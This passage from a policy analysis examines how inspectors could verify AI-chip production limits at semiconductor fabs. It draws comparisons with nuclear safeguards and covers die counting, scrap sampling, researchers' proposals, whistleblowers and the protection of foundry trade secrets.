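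A fab can keep a similar account of its wafers, since every blank has to end up as a finished wafer or as scrap. But a balanced account shows only that no wafers are missing. It balances whichever product the fab makes, because a wafer of accelerators counts the same as a wafer of phone processors and weighs practically the same.

Counting good dies would be more informative. A fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month, with about 540 good phone dies on each, should ship 21.6 million dies. If 300 of those wafers held accelerators, the fab would be short by 162,000 phone dies, or 0.75%, which is less than yields vary from month to month. At the scale of the Sophgo orders, about 3,000 wafers a month, the shortfall would be 7.5%, and inspectors might well ask why. A die count could therefore expose a large switch but not the slow one in the sampling example. HBM is the only part of the chain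 where material accounting would work roughly as it does for uranium, because HBM has few uses besides AI accelerators.

Environmental sampling has no good equivalent in a fab either. Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can measure single particles of uranium. One particle enriched above the declared level can reveal work that ended long before. Accelerators and phone processors leave the same residues, because the fab makes them from the same materials with the same machines. Scrap might be the closest substitute. If 45 of the 65 dies on a wafer work, the fab rejects the other 20, and inspectors could examine those and any broken wafers as well as the line itself. This would work only while the scrap was still on the site.

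At an enrichment plant, the operator shares control of the scales, so the IAEA can't treat them as independent. A fab's machine logs have the same weakness. For the plant, Goldston and colleagues would like a flow meter under the agency's own seal. Inspectors also learn little from the pipe monitors about a unit that the operator has shut down for maintenance. To avoid a visit each time, they suggest seals on important pipe connections and sensors for hydrogen fluoride. Re-piping would almost inevitably release some uranium hexafluoride, which forms hydrogen fluoride in moist air. Switching a fab to other chips on the same node requires only another set of masks and no comparable building work.

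Goldston and colleagues also insist on an extremely low rate of false alarms. That would be hard to achieve in a fab that checked every lot automatically. If the fab processed 1,600 lots a month and the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be about 19 false alarms a year. Inspectors would need a quick second check, such as opening the carrier, before they told any government.

### What researchers propose for fabs

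Few papers on verifying AI agreements go into detail about fabs. Barnett and colleagues grade the technological readiness of three measures for chip manufacturing, besides shutting fabs down and inspecting working ones. They rate readiness as high for spotting fabs under construction, medium for controlling equipment and materials, and low for checking that new chips contain working governance hardware (built-in circuits that could report a chip's location or limit its use).

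One plan they assess is a moratorium on producing new AI chips. They argue that rival states could verify it easily, because the states would only have to check that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. That is convincing if the fabs close, since a closed fab uses little electricity, but not if the fabs keep making phone processors, since they would still look busy from outside.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats fabs mainly as the place to start tracking AI chips. Inspectors would record each chip as it is made and then follow it. The paper considers this more reliable than searching for secret data centres. It assumes that the cheaters are well-resourced states and argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. At a fab, inspectors with a microscope could therefore start long before anyone had built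 tamper-proof sensors.

The paper also recommends interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, including on chip production. These could be especially valuable where sampling is weak, because an engineer who tunes the machines for a new accelerator knows what it is even if the fab makes only one lot. But nobody can put a reliable probability on someone coming forward, and speaking up could be very dangerous in some countries, so an assessor shouldn't shorten the estimated detection delay because of whistleblowers alone.

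### Would inspections give away trade secrets?

Foundries would probably object most to the access. Their recipes took years and billions of dollars to develop. Their customers don't want competitors to learn what they are making or how many chips they have ordered. An inspector from a rival country could also take home the knowledge to make better accelerators, which could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

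Inspectors don't need the most sensitive information. Die size, mask identity and the number of lots are enough for most checks, and none of them reveals how to etch a transistor. For doubtful cases, a sealed instrument could compare a wafer with a declared pattern and show only whether they match. Arms-control researchers have worked on similar devices for nuclear warheads, where the secrets are more dangerous. But both sides have to trust the instrument, and nobody seems to have built one for a fab.

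Centrifuge plants are an encouraging precedent because their operators also have designs to protect. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology agreed on a compromise under which inspectors can enter the cascade halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times and on routes that keep the most sensitive equipment out of sight. An inspected country can also reject individual inspectors proposed by the IAEA, so it doesn't have to admit a rival's engineers.

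Customers' order volumes are harder to protect. Companies could accept the publication of old figures, but an inspector needs each month's lot count during that month. The technical body would have to hold current data and keep it even from its member governments unless it found a discrepancy. TSMC would be trusting that body with the production plans of Apple, Nvidia and most of their competitors, so a single leak could end TSMC's cooperation.
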